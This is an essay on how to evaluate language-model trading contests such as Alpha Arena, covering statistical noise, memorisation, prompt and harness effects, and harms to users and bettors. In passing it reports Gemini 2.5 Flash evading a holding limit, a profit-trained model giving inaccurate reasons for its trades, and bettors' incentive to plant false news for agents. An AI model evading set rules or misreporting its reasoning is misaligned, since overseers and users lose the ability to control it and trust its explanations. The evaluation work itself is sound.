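Live trading tests a model on prices it cannot have memorised. Nof1 started Alpha Arena partly because fixed tests soon end up in training data, after which models can score well from memory. Backtests have the same weakness. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Showing the model real stock names did not improve its forecasts, so it may not have used these memories, but researchers cannot assume the same of every model and prompt.

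Live trading also takes some choices away from the researcher. In a backtest, the researcher decides what each trade costs and at what price it fills, and optimistic assumptions inflate the returns. In a real market, the exchange charges its own fees and other traders try to profit from the agent's mistakes.

Outsiders can also audit the result, because Hyperliquid's trading records are public. Lu used them to compare the Season 1.5 modes, but they show only the trades. During Season 1, Nof1 displayed each agent's market data and open positions on its website but kept the fixed instructions private, so nobody else can set up the same contest.

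Even with the full prompt, nobody could repeat the season, because each trading day happens only once. For example, a model released in 2027 can't trade live during the same 17 days in which Qwen beat GPT-5.

Nof1 acknowledged much of this while Season 1 was still running, listing prompt bias, small samples, a lack of statistical rigour and a short trading period among the season's flaws. In its earlier runs, the rankings and the correlations between models had changed from run to run. Nof1 did not expect any model to do well, warned that early successes might be luck, and said that one run could not identify a permanent "best" model. But its leaderboard ranked the models by account balance, which encourages people to assume that the top model will stay the best.

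### How long skill takes to show

Suppose an agent's true average return above the risk-free rate is μ a year and its volatility is σ. After T years, the average return it has actually earned will typically differ from μ by about σ/√T. A t-statistic divides the measured average by that error, so its expected value is about

t = μ/(σ/√T) = S√T

where S is the true annual Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually look for a t of at least 1.96 in either direction, which an agent with no skill would reach about 5% of the time.

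| True annual Sharpe ratio | Expected t after 17 days | Time until expected t reaches 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 15 years |
| 1 | 0.22 | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 0.43 | About a year |
| 3 | 0.65 | 5 months |
| 9.1 | 1.96 | 17 days |

A Sharpe ratio of 2 would be excellent for a professional fund. An agent that good would still have only about a 50% chance of passing the test after a year, and it would need two years for an 80% chance.

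Leverage does not shorten the wait, because it multiplies μ and σ by the same factor and leaves S unchanged. Recording the account's value every minute doesn't help either, because it improves the estimate of the volatility but not of the average return, which depends on where the account starts and ends. Trading more often helps only if the extra trades are profitable and largely independent of each other, in which case S is higher.

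In Wang's 26 backtests, each lasting about a year, the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, close to the 3.92 that the formula predicts. For a 17-day contest, the formula predicts a width of about 18, so an agent with a measured Sharpe ratio of 5 could have a true ratio anywhere from −4 to 14.

The ranking is just as unreliable. Suppose six agents are equally volatile, five have no skill, and the sixth has a true Sharpe ratio of 2. If their results are independent, the skilled agent finishes first about 27% of the time after 17 days, compared with 17% if it had no skill. After a year, it would finish first about 76% of the time. The closing date also matters a great deal. DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 in profit, according to ForkLog, but finished Season 1 in second place with a gain of $489.

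### Luck in sampling and timing

The formula covers luck in the market, but an agent's result also depends on luck in its own decisions, because a language model picks each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt.

DXRG measured this noise by comparing the results of identical prompt templates, which Barton and colleagues report finished about $3,500 apart. They do not give the number of agents behind that figure, so it is not directly comparable with the $1,742 gap between Qwen and DeepSeek in Season 1. DXRG now treats any difference smaller than the gap between identical templates as noise. Alpha Arena had no identical entrants, so Nof1 could not apply the same test.

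Even the minute at which an agent runs can decide whether it makes money. DXRG ran pairs of identical agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes, and reports three results:

| Pair | One agent | Its twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$88 | +$21 |
| 2 | +$17 | −$38 |
| 3 | +$9 | −$75 |

In every pair, one agent made money and the other lost money. If one agent is called later than the other, it receives slightly different prices, which can lead it to make a different trade. From then on, the two accounts hold different positions and the agents receive different prompts.

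Wang's agents used no leverage, but two runs of the same model over the same period finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The runs used different random labels in place of the stocks' names. When Wang reran a model with the same labels, the average difference was 5.4 points, although small changes to the code may have contributed. The average returns of the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

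Results on other benchmarks also vary between runs of the same model. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that in earlier tests of direct trading, returns varied at least as much between runs of one model as between models. *Business Arena* (2026), in which models run a simulated shop, is more encouraging. Differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between ten runs of the same model explained the other 35.2%. Averaging ten runs cuts the variation between runs to about a tenth, so differences between models would explain roughly 95% of the variation in the averages.

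But repeated runs remove only the luck in the agent's decisions. All the runs on the *Business Arena* leaderboard used the same simulated market, and a different market might have produced a different ranking. Fifty copies of Qwen trading in October 2025 would have shown how Qwen usually handled those 17 days. If the coin it usually bought happened to rise, nearly all fifty would have looked skilled. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten agents built on the same model have only about as much forecasting power as 1.4 independent forecasters.

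### The score also measures the harness

In its early runs, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models misread the order. If it had kept that order, its ranking would partly have reflected which models could read the list correctly.

In a draft of DXRG's prompt for DX Terminal Pro, the eighth paragraph stated that every trade costs 2.3% in fees, and agents mentioned this in 3% of their reasoning traces. DXRG moved the statement to the first paragraph in the next version, and agents mentioned it in 74%. Barton and colleagues attribute the increase to the new position because the model, the wording and the market were the same. However, they also tested minimum rates of inactivity in that version, so the move may not explain the whole increase.

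Mentioning fees more often did not help. Agents that read about fees first tended to reject trades before considering the market, and at one stage fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. DXRG brought this below 10% by placing the fee next to the tokens' typical daily moves of 10% to 50%. The order of other instructions also mattered. When a user's high-priority strategy came after the general rules on pacing, those rules still accounted for 68.6% of decisions not to trade.

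A contest that gives every model the same prompt may therefore still favour some of them, because organisers revise their prompts over many trial runs and the final version may suit some models better than others. Another DXRG test suggests how much of a system's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness. It measured how often a model correctly constructed an ordinary swap on an Ethereum exchange. Claude 4 managed 87% in May 2025 and Claude 4.6 managed 96% in March 2026. Adding DXRG's harness raised the figure to 99.9%, so the newer model removed most of the errors and the harness nearly all the rest. DXRG builds harnesses, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and constructing a valid swap is much easier than choosing a profitable one.

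### Replaying the same decisions

Market luck matters much less if every model faces the same situations. DXRG gave each model the same 416 situations, recorded over seven days. The average shortfalls of Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models were within about one basis point of each other, and none of the differences from the best model was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.46).

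The models did differ in how consistently they chose. In a separate part of the test, DXRG removed the option to stay out of the market and gave each model the same situation three times. Claude changed its coin or direction in 35% of 280 cases, while the Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. Claude's greater consistency didn't lead to better choices, as the models' trades all ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentiles of the available options, where chance gives 50.

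Barton and colleagues point out that a loosely worded strategy can allow several reasonable trades, so a changed choice is not necessarily a mistake. Such changes still affect how to interpret an arena, because a single Qwen account follows only one of many paths the model could have taken. A single Claude account is somewhat more typical of what Claude would do. The replay cannot establish how profitable the models would be in live trading, because their choices did not affect what they saw next.

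### What a short arena can measure

An agent called every two and a half minutes makes about 9,800 decisions in 17 days. These provide a lot of evidence about its habits, such as how often it trades, how much it stakes and how often it bets on falling prices, but very little about profit, because they all fall within one short stretch of market history.

In DX Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest setting for trading activity traded on 2.8% of calls, and those at the highest traded on 16.8%. If calls were independent, about 200 from each group would be enough to detect that difference, which would take less than nine hours at Alpha Arena's pace. Consecutive calls resemble each other, so a careful test would need more, but it would still take days rather than years. Barton and colleagues recommend measuring an agent's choices because they can be informative within a day, while its profits take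 weeks or longer.

Wang's prompt experiments measured behaviour and profit in the same runs. One rule required GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or hostile. This rule lowered the share in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. None of the rules changed returns by a measurable amount.

A short test can also show whether an agent borrows when it doesn't have to. Wang gave three models accounts that allowed positions worth twice their equity, and told them so in the prompt. None chose to borrow. The agents in Season 1 used leverage heavily, but Nof1's prompt introduced leverage and advised them to take fewer, larger positions. The comparison is loose because the models and assets were different, but it suggests that some of the risk seen in an arena comes from the organiser's prompt.

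A short contest can also test rule-following, because software can check every decision against the rule. A single evasion proves that an agent is capable of it, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash evaded the limit on holding. But the results apply to the model and harness together, since a model that obeys a stop-loss rule under one prompt may ignore it under another.

### What real money adds

Nof1 argues that paper trading misses problems with execution, better-informed counterparties and accountability. Human traders may also take different risks when the money is real. A language model has no money of its own at stake in either case, so if the prompt does not indicate whether the money is real, the model has no reason to decide differently until the real and paper accounts receive different fills.

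Slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price at which an order fills, is one source of such differences. When Claude made its 20x Bitcoin trade, the price in its prompt was $107,982.50 and the order filled at $108,026. The gap was 4 basis points of notional, or about $27, nearly as much as the fee for opening the position. Some of it probably arose because the price moved while the model was writing its answer. DXAP's simulation leaves out slippage by filling orders at the current price. *LiveTradeBench* also does not model how orders execute, and assumes that the agents' trades are too small to move prices. That assumption is reasonable for a small account trading large stocks, but would fail for thousands of agents buying the same memecoin.

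Funding is easier to simulate. Exchanges publish the rates, and a paper account could charge them every hour. DXAP's did not.

Liquidation matters most for a test of leverage. DXAP's simulation liquidates a position in any coin when its margin falls to 0.4% of notional value. Hyperliquid's thresholds are higher and vary by coin.

| Position | Fall that triggers liquidation on Hyperliquid | Fall that triggers it in DXAP's simulation |
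|---|---|---|
| Dogecoin at 5x | 15.8% | 19.7% |
| Dogecoin at 10x | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Bitcoin at 40x | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The simulation is fairly close at moderate leverage and far too lenient at the highest leverage each coin allows. Copying the exchange's published formula would fix this without any real money, although prices during a real wave of forced sales would still be hard to simulate.

Real users are the hardest part of a live arena to imitate. Before DX Terminal Pro, DXRG ran a play-money game with about 3,500 people and 36,651 agents. The agents rushed into popular tokens, much as they later did with real ether. But Barton and colleagues do not treat the game as evidence that a system is reliable with real money, and they want tests to cover the instructions people write when their own money is at stake. Someone might write "double my money" in a game but "sell if I lose 10%" when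 trading their savings, or the reverse.

Real money is most useful for checking execution and studying customers. It adds little to a comparison of models, and its cost is a drawback because an organiser who can afford only one account per model cannot separate skill from luck.

### Harm to users, viewers and bettors

The clearest harm was to people who funded experimental agents. In DX Terminal Pro, both a tournament and a study, the median account lost about half its stake. Barton and colleagues reply that participants knew the event was experimental and their money was at risk. Alpha Arena did not directly expose its viewers to such losses, because Nof1 supplied the money.

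Viewers could still lose money by copying the agents. The prompts on Nof1's website included each open position's leverage, stop-loss and target. Someone who copied DeepSeek's trades from its peak, when the account held more than $23,000, to the end would have lost over half their money. No published figures show how many people did this, so the danger from copy-trading has not been demonstrated.

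People did bet on the contest. The data site Struct shows 199 traders and $31,000 of volume in a contract on the winner of Season 1.5, and 131 traders and $52,000 of volume in one on whether Grok 4 would finish last. The second volume is more than the $40,000 that Grok 4's four accounts started with. Volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, so the sums at risk were smaller.

These bets give people a reason to interfere with the agents, for example by planting false news for them to read. They also make the organiser's decisions more consequential. The contracts depended on Nof1's leaderboard at the end of the competition, and the accounts kept trading for nine days after the official close. Nothing published suggests that anybody interfered with the result.

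### Does the publicity sell leverage?

Exchanges have a commercial reason to host trading contests, since they earn fees on the trading volume. In January 2026 Bybit (2026), a large crypto exchange, announced a contest in which outside AI teams would trade real money against its customers. The next month it offered about $1 million in prizes for an ordinary trading contest, and reported that the previous edition had generated over $100 billion of volume in eight weeks. If Bybit kept one basis point (0.01%) of that volume, it earned over $10 million.

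These figures do not show that AI contests attract new customers or lead people to use more leverage. Alpha Arena may have discouraged some people, since most of its accounts publicly lost money. Sina describes Alpha Arena's purpose as observing models under real financial constraints rather than selling trading tools. That description fits the first two seasons better than it fits Nof1's plan to let the public build agents on its platform.

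Imitation software makes it easy for people who have watched a contest to run their own. NOFX has a competition mode in which Qwen and DeepSeek trade against each other on the user's own exchange accounts, with a recommended stake of at least $500 each. It gives the models nearly the same price data and indicators as Alpha Arena did, which suggests that its developers copied the design, but it allows leverage of up to 50x instead of 20x. The developers promise that strategies will "automatically compete and select the best". In DXRG's fleet, however, an agent's past rank barely predicted its next one, so a user who gives more money to last week's winner is probably rewarding luck. The developers warn that trading with NOFX carries significant risk, but their instructions give no results from users, so the size of the harm is unknown.

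A contest scored on profit may also encourage developers to train models for profit. DXRG has started to train its own, but it did so because it found no difference between existing models in its replay, not because of an arena. Training on 41,203 recorded turns of its agents improved a model's score on DXRG's internal test from 119 to 96 (lower is better), and the company plans to use reinforcement learning next. xAI let an unreleased version of Grok compete in Season 1.5, but there is no public evidence that a leading AI company has trained a model to win a trading contest. If one did, it would need to watch for the problem reported in *Trade-R1*, where a model trained only on profit gave much less accurate reasons for its trades.

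Market impact is the least pressing concern at today's scale because the 32 accounts in Season 1.5 held $320,000 in total. It would become a serious concern if thousands of customers ran the winning agent with leverage in a thinly traded coin, a scenario no arena has tested.

### A better arena

Most of the statistical problems can be solved cheaply. An organiser could run many paper accounts for each model and stagger their starting times to average out lucky or unlucky timing. Given Wang's average gap of 5.2 points between runs, the organiser would need about 7 runs of each model for an even chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two models, and about 14 for an 80% chance. At the prices in DXRG's replay, 17 days of decisions every two and a half minutes would cost about $4,800 per account with Claude Fable 5 and $190 with Qwen3.7-Plus. Deciding every 15 minutes would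 reduce these costs to about $800 and $32.

An arena should include two identical agents under different names. If they finish $3,000 apart, a $2,000 gap between two models is weak evidence that one trades better. Running every model in two or three different harnesses would also show whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt changes.

Each agent's return should be compared with a control, the simplest of which is buying and holding the same coins. An unleveraged version of each agent's trades, scaled down so that total notional never exceeds the account's value, would show how much of the result came from position size. A random control could keep the timing, size, leverage and direction of each trade but pick the coin at random. If the direction were also random, an agent that was long in a rising market would seem skilled. Wang ran a similar test on stocks, replacing each one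 with a random stock from the same sector 1,000 times. Outsiders could already run such a test on Alpha Arena's public trades.

Organisers should also publish their measures and closing date in advance. When DXRG tried 35 overlapping definitions of one pattern, only one appeared profitable, which is what chance would produce. One of its p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in, so the conclusion depended on when somebody looked. DXRG now calculates uncertainty from separate market days, because treating every position as independent had made its ranges about 2.5 times too narrow, as if each piece of evidence had been counted six times.

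Backtests can cover crashes that a short season misses, but they are valid only if no future information reaches the agent. To detect such leaks, Wang replaced all prices and news after a chosen day with random data and checked that the agent's earlier prompts stayed the same. The check caught 36 of 48 planted leaks with the package's preset days, and all 48 when Wang instead chose days when the agent made decisions.

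Some researchers change the task to reduce the noise. In *AlphaForgeBench*, models write a trading strategy as code, which produces exactly the same trades every time it runs on the same data. This tests strategy design, not live judgement. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores forecasts of real events instead. If the market gives an event probability b, the agent gives it p, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the agent's score is

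δ = (b − x)² − (p − x)²

which is positive when the agent was closer to the truth. If the true probability is q, the variance of δ is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². Suppose the agent is exactly right and the market is off by 5 percentage points on events with a probability near one half. The expected t-statistic is then 0.05√n after n independent questions and reaches 1.96 after about 1,540. With errors of 10 points, it takes about 380. Hundreds of unrelated questions can resolve in the same month, whereas six cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together.

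A real-money stage could follow with a few small accounts, mainly to measure how far actual fills and liquidations differ from simulated ones. The organiser could cap effective leverage at 2 and close any account that loses 20%. These limits would hide how much risk a reckless agent would have taken, so the simulated accounts should run without them, and the real-money harness should log both the position each agent requested and the smaller one it executed.

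*Agentic Trading* recommends that researchers report a sealed test period, execution costs and full logs. For an arena, useful logs would include the complete prompts, the model versions and every reply, failed order and fill. Publishing them live would help copy-traders and anyone who wants to trade ahead of the agents. Until the season ends, Nof1 or another organiser could withhold the account addresses and publish only a cryptographic hash of each day's records. This short code would no longer match the records if somebody altered them later.
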